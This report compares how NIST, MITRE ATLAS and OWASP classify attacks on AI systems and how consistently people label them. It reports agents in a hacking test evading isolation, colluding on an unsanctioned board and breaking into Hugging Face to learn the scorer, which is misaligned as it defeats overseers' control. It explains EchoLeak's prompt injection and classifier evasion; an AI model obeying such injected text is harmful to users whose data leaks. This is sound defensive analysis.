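Poisoning still works on the complaint sorter, since a trigger planted in the LLM's training data can make it wrongly label a complaint as urgent. The tester can count these errors as easily as a spam filter's. Success was harder to measure for the chatbot because its task is open-ended, although the planted behaviour is in the model in both cases.

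With its output restricted, the model can no longer reproduce passages of training text, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. The text is still in the parameters, and an attacker might in principle extract a little of it through a long series of answers. The attacker also loses the token scores needed to recover the final layer. Membership inference becomes harder for the same reason, but researchers have designed versions that need only labels.

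The two-label rule may not prevent an energy-latency attack. If the software waits for the LLM to finish before checking its answer, a malicious complaint can still make the LLM write 4,000 tokens. The attack succeeds even if the software then discards them, because its aim is to waste computation and time.

If the company keeps the deployment but replaces the LLM with logistic regression, the long replies and the memorised passages disappear, because the new model can't generate text. Membership inference may become easier, because the shadow models an attacker needs for it take less compute to train. If the company retrains either model every night on new complaints, customers can poison it.

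| What changes | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|
| The model can reproduce training text word for word | The model, though the software decides whether the text gets out |
| The cost of an answer varies widely | The model, within limits that the developer sets |
| Shadow models are too expensive for attackers | The size of the model |
| Nobody can simply count wrong answers | The task |
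| Token scores reveal part of the model | The settings of the service |
| Strangers can poison the model after release | The decision to retrain on public input |
| One poisoned model harms many organisations | The way suppliers distribute models |
| A hostile input leads to an action | The tools and permissions the owner provides |

Only the first three rows concern the model itself, and an owner can often limit the harm even in those cases. An analyst who has recorded a system as generative still needs to find out whether the service returns scores, how long its replies can be, and whether it learns from its users.

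## Translating a classification from one taxonomy to another

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. They named the attack EchoLeak and called it an "LLM scope violation". Microsoft officially described it as "AI command injection", as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Under NIST's taxonomy it is indirect prompt injection, and a developer using OWASP's 2026 list could reasonably file it under any of three risks. Anyone counting such attacks across several organisations has to know which of these labels match.

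A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. One-to-one matches are rare, mainly because the taxonomies classify different kinds of things. "Privacy compromise" in NIST's taxonomy is an attacker's goal, while "LLM Prompt Injection" in ATLAS is a technique that can serve many goals. "Excessive agency" in OWASP's list is a weakness in a system's design that exists whether or not anyone attacks it. An attacker can exploit that weakness through prompt injection, but the two categories are not equivalent.

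To compare such categories, the analyst can treat each one as a set of incidents. One set contains incidents in which hostile text misled a model, and the other, incidents in which a system had more power than its job required. The sets overlap, but neither contains the other, so no general match exists, and the analyst can only decide whether a particular incident belongs to both. A NIST class and an ATLAS technique are closer in kind, so the analyst can often match them once and reuse the result.

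### Marking the matches

Let S be the set of attacks in the category the analyst starts from, and T the set in the category they are translating into. Four marks cover most cases:

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | S = T | NIST's evasion and "Evade AI Model" in ATLAS |
| Broader | T contains S and more | From NIST's "compromising connected resources" to "LLM Data Leakage" in ATLAS |
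| Narrower | T contains only part of S | From "LLM Jailbreak" in ATLAS to NIST's jailbreak |
| Absent | No category T covers S | From NIST's evasion to OWASP's language model list |

Even the "exact" example is only as close as two independently written definitions are likely to get.

A match marked as broader in one direction is narrower in the other. Translating into a broader category is safer, because translating into a narrower one always requires evidence that the original label doesn't contain. Suppose a company has recorded 12 direct prompting attacks and 8 indirect injections. If it translates them into a scheme with a single category for prompt injection, it gets 20, which is correct but less informative. To split the 20 back into 12 and 8, it would have to reread the records.

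Some pairs of categories overlap only partly. NIST's prompt extraction covers getting a model to reveal its system prompt or other hidden text in its input. The nearest ATLAS technique, "Extract LLM System Prompt", covers only the system prompt, but it also includes reading that prompt from a configuration file without prompting the model. The solution is to split the categories. Extracting a system prompt by prompting the model fits both. Extracting other hidden text belongs under "LLM Data Leakage" in ATLAS, and reading a system prompt from a file has no class in NIST's taxonomy.

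Before choosing any labels, the analyst should write down in plain language who the attacker was, what they changed, which component failed and what they gained. The analyst should then compare this description with each scheme's definitions, since names can mislead, and record the edition of each scheme. Translating the result back into the original scheme is a quick check. If the label is different, the translation has lost information.

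The plain description also lets someone reclassify the incident later. For the 2026 language model list, OWASP's contributors collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, according to Invicti, a web security company. Only 6,639 had enough detail to classify, so a crosswalk can't translate the other 1,075 into another taxonomy.

### Three incidents in four schemes

#### EchoLeak

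*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's findings. The attacker could not log in to Copilot and could only send messages to the company. The email was worded like ordinary business correspondence, which got it past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected prompts. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's hidden instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically fetched the image through a trusted Microsoft service, which sent the details to the attacker.

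The employee had to use Copilot but didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

In NIST's taxonomy, EchoLeak is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) that compromised connected resources (NISTAML.039), because the stolen details came from files and messages that Copilot could read. An analyst who searched the taxonomy by method might instead choose NISTAML.036, where Vassilev and colleagues mention using images to leak data. But that class covers information from the user's own conversation, so it applies to EchoLeak only if the stolen details included something the employee had typed.

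The email also got past a predictive model, the classifier meant to detect injected prompts. That step is evasion, and probably black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), since nothing suggests that Aim had the classifier's parameters. This step should have a separate line in the record because a different component failed.

Two ATLAS techniques fit the main attack: the indirect form of "LLM Prompt Injection" (AML.T0051.001) and "LLM Data Leakage" (AML.T0057). The second is broader than NISTAML.039 because it covers leaks from connected sources, other users and training data. ATLAS also includes a similar case from 2023, in which the security blog Embrace the Red demonstrated that a shared document could make Google's assistant Bard put a user's conversation into the address of an image. Google had restricted where images could come from, but the script that received the data was on a Google domain.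 AML.T0057 fits both attacks, while NIST's taxonomy separates them because the Bard attack leaked a conversation (NISTAML.036) and EchoLeak leaked files.

The Bard case also casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, because the Bard attack came earlier and also took data from a product in public use. EchoLeak did require less of the victim, who did not have to open the attacker's document.

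MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as an "incident" or an "exercise". The Bard demonstration is an exercise, and EchoLeak would be too, because researchers carried it out. NIST's classes and OWASP's risks have no such label, so readers of a record translated from ATLAS can easily mistake a demonstration for a crime.

Three entries in OWASP's 2026 language model list apply to EchoLeak: prompt injection (LLM01), sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) and improper output handling (LLM10). According to Invicti, the 2026 edition explicitly extends improper output handling to software that fetches content automatically when it displays an answer. Reddy and Gujral also apply "excessive agency" to Copilot's retrieval of the email. That is debatable because Copilot is meant to read email, although it arguably did not need to combine a stranger's email with confidential files.

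The agent list fits less well because its first risk, goal hijacking (ASI01), describes the attack only if Copilot counts as an agent. In this attack Copilot retrieved documents and wrote an answer, and Reddy and Gujral note that it couldn't send email on its own. If the software searches before every answer regardless of the model's output, Copilot shouldn't be called an agent.

#### A phishing detector

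ATLAS also includes the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a security company's logs. The company's detector combined several image classifiers that each looked for a different sign of phishing. The attackers altered brand logos, which fooled the classifier that checks whether a page resembles a known brand, but the other classifiers still flagged the pages.

MITRE calls the case an "attempted evasion", which is right for the detector as a whole, although the attack did evade the brand classifier. An analyst who translates the case should therefore say which component the label describes, because two analysts could otherwise report opposite results from the same logs.

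The class is easy to translate. It is evasion (NISTAML.022) in NIST's taxonomy and "Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015) in ATLAS. MITRE also has a tactic called Defense Evasion, for avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and gives malware detectors as an example. A disguised program that got past a malware detector would therefore receive the same labels as the phishing pages.

OWASP's language model list has no entry for either attack, so the analyst should write "absent" rather than choose the risk with the most similar name. "Data and model poisoning" would be wrong because the attackers changed no training data, and "misinformation" would be wrong because the detector doesn't generate text. If the record needs an OWASP label, the right one is "input manipulation" from the older machine learning list.

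#### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that a large group of its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked.

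Most of the schemes classify attacks on AI systems, but here the AI systems were the attackers. NIST's taxonomy has no class for the break-in. It was an attack on Hugging Face's computers, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. It was also a failure of OpenAI's own agents, and the motive that METR describes came from the test rather than from an outsider's hidden instructions. If the agents had replaced a model on Hugging Face with a tampered one, that would have been model poisoning.

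ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, is the best place to look up the steps of the intrusion. Some steps may also be in ATLAS, which includes techniques such as exploiting a flaw in a public website.

The closest match for OpenAI's side of the event is "rogue agents" (ASI10), a category in OWASP's agent list for agents that act against their owner's wishes. "Excessive agency" in OWASP's language model list applies if the agents had more permissions or freedom than the test required. Both are risks for the agents' owner to manage, so they would be odd labels in Hugging Face's records. The two companies need different classifications of the same event, linked by a shared reference.

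This table compares each label with a plain description of the incident:

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Phishing detector | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | A stranger's email makes an assistant leak data it can read | An altered input makes a classifier give a wrong answer | A developer's agents break into another company |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | NISTAML.015 with .039: exact | NISTAML.022: exact | Absent |
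| ATLAS, release 2026.07 | AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0057: broader | AML.T0015: exact | Absent for the whole event; single steps may match |
| OWASP language model list, 2026 | LLM01, LLM02 and LLM10: broader | Absent | LLM03, excessive agency, if the agents had needless freedom: broader |
| OWASP agent list | ASI01, if Copilot counts as an agent: broader | Absent | ASI10: broader |

### Where the schemes disagree

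Some mismatches remain even when two schemes describe the same kind of thing, because their authors disagree about what belongs together.

Taxonomies classify jailbreaks, for example, in different ways. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method, and they put jailbreaks under prompt injection because both usually consist of text that misleads a model. MITRE lists "LLM Jailbreak" and "LLM Prompt Injection" as separate techniques, and its descriptions suggest two reasons. First, a prompt injection is often an attacker's way into a system, while a jailbreak removes safeguards that block an attacker's further aim, such as using a tool. Second, an attacker who has a model's weights can jailbreak it by retraining it, without writing a prompt. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by who carries it out and why.

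MITRE's separation is the safest choice for keeping records, because an analyst can merge two categories later but can't easily divide one. Translating MITRE's jailbreak into NIST's terms requires knowing how the attack was carried out. It is NISTAML.018 if a user wrote a prompt, and fine-tuning circumvention, which has no identifier, if the attacker retrained the model.

The disagreement over "privacy" and "confidentiality" is mostly about words. Kiribuchi and colleagues relate attacks to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security staff already use. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy", as machine learning researchers do, and there is also a technical argument for that term. Cryptographic methods can keep data confidential throughout training, but the finished model may still reveal some of it in its answers. Readers could take "confidentiality" to mean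 that protecting the data during training was enough.

The two headings cover almost the same attacks, although their ordinary meanings differ. EchoLeak could have exposed a company's project plans without revealing anything about a person, and that would still be a privacy compromise in NIST's taxonomy. A count of privacy compromises can therefore include leaks that involve no personal data.

Schemes also differ on whether they treat "supply chain" as an attacker's goal or as a means to one. NIST's index lists supply chain attacks beside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, as if they were a fifth goal, but the taxonomy's diagrams show no such goal. Vassilev and colleagues give these attacks a separate heading because AI developers depend on other people's data, models and plugins, and managing those dependencies takes a combination of old and new methods. ATLAS classifies supply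 chain compromise as a technique, while OWASP lists it as a risk. An SC Media article produced with OWASP says the risk includes third-party models, training data, adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) and other model files.

Treating the supply chain as a route for attacks makes more sense, since a tampered model can arrive from a supplier whether the attacker wants to steal data or cause errors. To translate OWASP's supply chain risk into a NIST class, an analyst therefore has to find out what the supplier delivered. A poisoned model is NISTAML.051, poisoned data belongs to one of the data poisoning classes, and a file that runs malicious code when opened has no NIST class.

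The dispute about misinformation is more substantial. OWASP ranks it seventh among the risks to language model applications, although a model can invent facts without any attacker. Invicti reports that the incident data placed it far higher than the community's vote did, which is a good argument for including it in a list of things that go wrong, but it fits poorly in catalogues of security flaws. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE, the catalogue of software weaknesses, and found at least one counterpart for every risk except misinformation. Their explanation is that misinformation comes from how these models generate text, not from a conventional programming mistake.

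NIST's taxonomy includes false or harmful output only when an attacker caused it, so an analyst should split OWASP's entry by cause. If a third party's hidden instructions made a chatbot give false answers, the classes are NISTAML.015 (indirect prompt injection) and NISTAML.027 (misaligned outputs). If a user got past a restriction to make the chatbot write propaganda, the attack is a jailbreak. If the chatbot simply made a mistake, NIST's taxonomy has no class for it.

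This last case is part of a wider disagreement about whether taxonomies should include accidents. Vassilev and colleagues exclude them because research on adversarial machine learning doesn't cover them. This division is sound because accidents happen on whatever inputs a system ordinarily receives, while an attacker searches for the rare input that makes it fail, so a low accident rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. Broader schemes such as AVID include failures of every kind, which helps when nobody yet knows the cause. A record can serve both purposes if it has an "attacker" field with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown".

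The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify as "yes" or "no". METR describes purposeful behaviour, which doesn't sound like an accident, but OpenAI had not authorised it. MITRE's free-text field for the "actor" in a case study is more useful here, because the analyst can write "OpenAI's agents, acting without authorisation".

### Checking a published crosswalk

Kiribuchi and colleagues' guide, published in June 2025, includes tables that match its attack types to NIST's taxonomy and to ATLAS. The tables save a lot of work, but some of their entries need correcting.

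One of the guide's eleven types is adversarial fine-tuning, which normally means retraining a model on chosen examples to weaken its safeguards. It almost exactly matches NIST's fine-tuning circumvention, which Vassilev and colleagues describe in their text. But the NIST table has a dash beside adversarial fine-tuning, and Kiribuchi and colleagues list it among the attacks that NIST's report doesn't cover.

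Kiribuchi and colleagues probably omitted fine-tuning circumvention because they worked from NIST's index, which leaves it out. Their table contains 22 of the index's 23 identifiers and no attacks that lack an identifier. A crosswalk built from the index will miss any such attack. The correct entry for fine-tuning circumvention is "exact, no identifier".

The same table has a dash for code injection, which includes model files that run malicious code. The dash is correct because the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy deliberately excludes such files. A crosswalk should give a reason for each absence, such as "out of scope" or "not found", since readers can't tell a real gap from an oversight by a dash alone.

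The ATLAS table also has a dash for adversarial fine-tuning. That entry may have been correct in 2025, but it is now out of date. In release 2026.07, MITRE includes fine-tuning that reduces refusals under "LLM Jailbreak", so the match is "broader". Whether OWASP's list has a match is less certain. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the 2026 risk of hidden context exposure as covering "fine-tuning subversion", but SC Media's description of that risk mentions only system prompts, tool descriptions and similar hidden material. One summary that other summaries don't support is not enough evidence to enter a match.

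Kiribuchi and colleagues also match "LLM Data Leakage" in ATLAS only to the extraction of training data. MITRE's description includes data from sources connected to the model, the kind EchoLeak exposed. An analyst who relied on the table would not find the ATLAS technique that covers EchoLeak.

The guide's criticism of NIST's overlapping classes is fair in general but goes too far in one case. Kiribuchi and colleagues say that indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) describe identical attacks in terms of different objectives. Vassilev and colleagues use .027 for indirect injections that violate integrity, while .015 also covers those that damage availability or privacy. Misaligned outputs is therefore the narrower class, and merging the two loses information about the attacker's goal.

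#### Why two crosswalks don't make a third

It is tempting to use the guide as a bridge from NIST's taxonomy to ATLAS, since it has a table for each. This works only when the categories keep getting broader. If every attack in S is in T, and every attack in T is in U, then every attack in S is in U:

$$S \subseteq T \ \text{ and } \ T \subseteq U \ \Rightarrow\ S \subseteq U$$

But if we know only that S and U are both parts of T, we can't infer how they relate to each other. They may have no attacks in common.

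The guide's prompt injection category matches six NIST identifiers and four ATLAS techniques. Joining the tables on that category produces 24 pairs, some of which match different attacks. For example, NIST's prompt extraction is paired with ATLAS's "RAG Poisoning", although prompt extraction takes hidden text out of a system and RAG Poisoning puts hostile text in. Comparing the definitions directly would avoid this mistake.

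False matches can also arise from analogies, as in Singh and colleagues' table, which matches prompt injection to five CWE entries. One of these, CWE-1427, is a weakness specific to language models and a real counterpart, but another, SQL injection, is only an analogy. The comparison is useful for their purpose, which is to relate new risks to familiar ones. In a crosswalk for counting incidents, however, it would record an attack on a chatbot as an attack on a database. Such a crosswalk should put analogies in a separate column or omit them.

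Official crosswalks need the same care. OWASP (2026) says its new language model list maps each risk to frameworks including NIST, ATLAS and CWE, but NIST publishes many documents. Cyber Security News names two, the AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI, which are about managing risk and don't use the NISTAML identifiers. Reddy and Gujral's table for EchoLeak refers to another NIST publication, a catalogue of security controls. The table matches the retrieval of the hostile email to "least privilege", which is a precaution the company could take, not a class of attack.

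### When the numbers change

Because OWASP numbers its risks by rank, old numbers soon go out of date. The numbers in Reddy and Gujral's table come from the 2023 edition, and four of the five have changed meaning since:

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
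| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |

Reddy and Gujral used "LLM08" to mean that Copilot had excessive agency. If an analyst copies the code from that table into a database that uses the 2026 list, the new record will misclassify EchoLeak as exposing hidden material such as a system prompt, which was not what the attacker took.

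A source's year of publication doesn't reliably show which edition it uses. Singh and colleagues state that their 2026 paper uses the 2025 numbers, so "LLM08" there means embedding weaknesses. A Cyber Security News article about the 2026 list gives unbounded consumption its 2025 number, LLM10, although SC Media and CyberSaint both place it sixth. "OWASP 2026" could mean either the 2026 LLM list or OWASP's agent list, which OWASP published in December 2025 with "2026" in its full title.

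Moving between editions needs the same four marks as moving between schemes, because an entry's number can change while its content stays the same. According to Invicti, vector and embedding weaknesses moved from LLM08 to LLM09 with the same scope, so the match is exact. System prompt leakage (LLM07 in 2025) became hidden context exposure (LLM08 in 2026), which covers any hidden operational material. That match is broader, so a rise in reports between the two years might reflect only the wider definition.

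ATLAS has the opposite problem, because MITRE may keep a technique's identifier but change its name. Kiribuchi and colleagues list AML.T0015 as "Evade ML Model", and it is now "Evade AI Model". Searching for the identifier still works, but searching for the old name might not. For OWASP's lists, the name is more reliable than the number. The simplest protection in both cases is to record the identifier, name and edition together, for example "LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure".

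## Testing whether people apply the categories consistently

One analyst may classify the CV with the white text as "evasion" and another as "indirect prompt injection". Both answers are defensible, but if an organisation pools their records, its statistics will depend on who classified each case. Before adopting a scheme, an organisation can test it for coverage (whether every case fits somewhere), agreement (whether people working separately choose the same label) and accuracy (whether the labels match a carefully checked answer key).

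A classification scheme can have high coverage or agreement and still be useless. A scheme with a single category called "AI attack" would have perfect coverage and perfect agreement, but analysts couldn't use it to distinguish one attack from another. Two analysts can also agree on a wrong classification because they share a misunderstanding.

### Coverage

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats to AI systems into nine domains. Huwyler tested the domains on 133 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and every incident fitted one of them.

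| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

This is weak evidence for the scheme because its largest domain, misuse, is so broad. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and "shadow AI", which usually means employees using AI tools without approval. The domain therefore covers both a stranger hijacking an email assistant, which NIST's taxonomy classifies as indirect prompt injection, and an employee pasting a memo into an unapproved chatbot, which NIST's taxonomy doesn't count as an attack. Someone who labelled all 133 incidents "misuse" without reading them would match Huwyler's labels 61% of the time.

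A coverage test also doesn't show whether each case fits only one domain. Huwyler lists "oracle/extraction attacks" in his adversarial domain and "model extraction/theft" under intellectual property. He puts tainted open-source models under poisoning, but compromised pre-trained models under supply chain. An analyst could therefore file a stolen or tampered model under either of two domains, and coverage would still be 100%. Huwyler doesn't report how many people labelled the incidents or how often they agreed.

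His descriptions of the test also conflict. In his methods section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures. In his results, the incidents come from less than six months of 2025, and misuse is the most common failure. The 61% is best treated as provisional until he explains these differences.

A failed coverage test is more informative than a successful one, because a single attack that fits nowhere proves there is a gap. NIST's index has such a gap for fine-tuning circumvention. But widening a category or adding one called "other" will always make a taxonomy pass. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether categories can cover everything without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative. It adds that categories can go out of date. A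 taxonomy based on the AI methods in use before transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs, would now put most incidents under "other". A coverage result should therefore include the share of cases in the largest category and in "other".

### Agreement between labellers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two people label the same way. The trouble is that they will sometimes agree by luck, especially if there are few categories or one is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

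$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used every label as often as before. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose Carla and Dev each label the same 100 prompting attacks as direct or indirect:

| | Dev: direct | Dev: indirect | Total |
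|---|---|---|---|
| Carla: direct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Carla: indirect | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 attacks, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, they would both say "direct" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say "indirect" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. This is below the range of about 0.6 to 0.8 that researchers conventionally call "substantial", even though they agree on 70% of the attacks.

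Labelling fewer cases also makes the estimate of kappa less precise. An approximate 95% interval for Carla and Dev's kappa runs from 0.19 to 0.56. If they had labelled only 20 attacks with the same proportions, it would run from −0.04 to 0.79, which is compatible with anything from chance to very good agreement.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every case belongs to one category. For *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agents (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), two people independently coded 98 sources. On whether a source had an empirical component, they agreed 98.98% of the time, but kappa was about zero. Those figures would result if one coder gave all 98 sources the same answer and the other gave it to 97, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 98.98%. A team whose incidents are nearly all prompt injections would have this problem, so it should include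 plenty of rarer attacks in its test.

#### Disagreeing about what to count

Truong-Le and colleagues report 78.62% agreement on the class of attack, with a kappa of 0.75 across eight classes. This is a good result, but it covers only 159 attacks. One coder found 280 attacks in the sources and the other found 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared on both lists. The coders often disagreed about whether something counted as an attack, or whether a source described one attack or two.

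The coders chose the same class for 125 attacks, or only 34% of the 367 if every unmatched record counts as a disagreement. This scoring is harsh because one decision to split an attack can create several unmatched records. But anyone who counts attacks has to deal with disagreements about how to divide them as well as how to classify them. The coders also differed a good deal on what each safeguard acts on, with a kappa of 0.37.

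#### What is known about NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS

Truong-Le and colleagues used their own classes. Searches of recent preprints turned up no study in which several people independently labelled the same attacks under NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS, although one may exist elsewhere. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*. They used software built on a ChatGPT model to extract attackers' tactics and techniques from over 300 articles, but that doesn't show whether people would agree. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that some NIST classes overlap, which suggests where labellers might differ, but not how often.

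ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, so studies of ATT&CK suggest how consistently people might apply ATLAS. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labelled sentences from reports about cyberattacks and reached an average kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques. Agreement was below the study's threshold of 0.7 for 49 of those techniques. The annotators had already relabelled 981 sentences with low agreement, so their first labels were presumably less consistent.

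*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.76 for ATT&CK labels before anyone resolved the disagreements. Some disagreements concerned sentences that described a technique's effect without naming the technique. This could be a serious problem for AI incidents, because a news story may report only that a chatbot leaked data. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether existing ATT&CK labels were correct. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.67.

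People might label more consistently with ATLAS because it has fewer techniques, or less consistently because many of its definitions are newer. These results are only a rough guide to ATLAS, and an even rougher one to NIST's taxonomy, which has a different structure.

#### Tests that are too easy

*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) on 50 incidents, but both sets of labels came from the same author, three days apart. The result therefore shows only that the author was consistent, perhaps with some help from memory. A colleague might interpret the definitions differently.

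*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a better test. An outside engineer who received only the definitions and the incident descriptions labeled 20 incidents, and every label matched the author's. However, two people who disagree on 14% of cases in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20.

Some researchers use several LLMs as labellers, which is much cheaper than using people. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agreement among LLMs does not replace agreement among people. Models trained on similar text may share the same misreading.

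### Accuracy: the OWASP incident study

Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested labels against an answer key in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help to lead the OWASP list, so they were checking their own project. They openly report the weak results and describe the study as exploratory rather than an official OWASP document.

They used the 6,639 classifiable incidents collected for the 2026 list, 6,297 from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a collection of reported AI harms and controversies. Three LLMs (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately matched each incident to one of 20 entries: the ten on the published list, six new candidates and four narrower risks that OWASP had folded into the ten. A human reviewer then decided the correct labels for 1,200 incidents, and those labels became the answer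 key.

The results depend on precision and recall. Precision is the share of incidents given a label that actually fit it, and recall is the share of incidents fitting a label that were given it.

| Entry | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% | None reported |
| Supply chain | 93% | None reported |
| Cross-modal safety bypass (getting past safeguards with images, video or audio) | 44% | Overlaps with misinformation and hostile uses of AI |
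| Compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion | 33% | Only one observation, so the figure means very little |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% | Confused with prompt injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | Confused with data and model poisoning |

Hidden context exposure is hard to separate from prompt injection because an attacker may extract a system prompt to write a better injection. Both labels are then correct, but the person classifying the attack can choose only one.

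Lambros and Wilson use the 2025 numbering, so their 13% for "LLM08" refers to vector and embedding weaknesses, not hidden context exposure.

#### What 13% precision does to a count

If the classifier labels 100 incidents as vector and embedding weaknesses, about 13 of those labels are correct. The other 87 incidents belong under another entry or none. Some of them probably should have been counted as data and model poisoning, so the errors distort that count too.

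The true total isn't necessarily 13 either, because the classifier will have missed some cases. If its recall is r, the estimated total is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.13}{r}$$

A recall of 50% gives 26 cases, and a recall of 10% gives 130. The original count of 100 could therefore be much too high or somewhat too low, and we can't tell which from precision alone. Lambros and Wilson say that low-precision entries get large upward corrections because much of their count is noise. This seems backwards, since removing wrong labels lowers a count and only adding missed cases can raise it. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate recall for vector and embedding weaknesses, so that risk's place in their combined ranking comes entirely from the expert vote.

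#### How reliable the answer key is

One person, the project's author, decided all 1,200 labels in the answer key. For each incident, the author chose a label from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but the final label did in 46% (553 cases).

If the 75% applies to the whole set, about 900 first labels differed from the consensus. The reviewer must have changed at least 347 of them to the models' answer after seeing it. The reviewer may have been correcting real mistakes or deferring to the models. Either way, the answer key isn't fully independent of the models it is used to evaluate.

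Lambros and Wilson call the lack of a second reviewer the study's central limitation. They published the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final decision for every incident in the key, so another team could label the same incidents and calculate the missing kappa.

About 38% of the incidents in the answer key belong to none of the 20 entries. The classifier behind the ranking never classifies an incident that way, so it can be right about at most about 62% of them. But the paper also says that the models could mark an incident "out of scope" and did so 2,394 times. It seems to describe two classifiers without clearly separating them.

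The study supports a rough ranking of the entries by frequency much better than it supports the label on any particular incident. The authors' ranking had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from the answer key, where 1 would mean an identical order. A ranking can be accurate despite many wrong labels because the errors can cancel out or be too few to change an entry's position. Four LLMs did no better than the authors' existing classifier, but all four date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better.

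The classifier did much worse on agents. When it classified 46 agent incidents curated by a separate OWASP group against the same 20 entries, it reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. Lambros and Wilson describe this as modest corroboration, and it does beat the roughly 5% expected from choosing entries at random. But the low match rate suggests that counts of attacks on agents made this way may be unreliable.

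#### Experts and incidents

The authors also compared how experts and incidents rank the risks. About 29 practitioners had scored the importance of each one. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the agreement could be due to chance. (This kappa compares two rankings, so it says nothing about whether two people would give an incident the same label.)

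| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 |
| Exploiting the interface between models and tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Using LLMs as weapons | 17 | 8 |

The rankings measure different things, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is wrong. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection causes few public incidents because developers defend against it, and that memory poisoning is too new to have caused many. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. OWASP's 2026 list gives the expert vote three times the weight of the incidents.

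Misinformation's high rank is especially uncertain because it relies on the AIAAIC incidents, for which nobody measured precision. For 16 of the 20 entries, nobody measured recall on those incidents either, so the authors' model starts from an assumed recall of about 1%. With an assumed precision of 50%, each labelled incident then counts as roughly 50 real ones. If misinformation is one of the 16 entries, the assumed recall may account for much of its rank.

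Some of the confusion arises because the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a hostile use of AI and, if it gets past a content filter, a cross-modal safety bypass. Researchers can correct for mistakes they have measured, but no correction can settle which of these three reasonable labels is right.

### What incident records leave out

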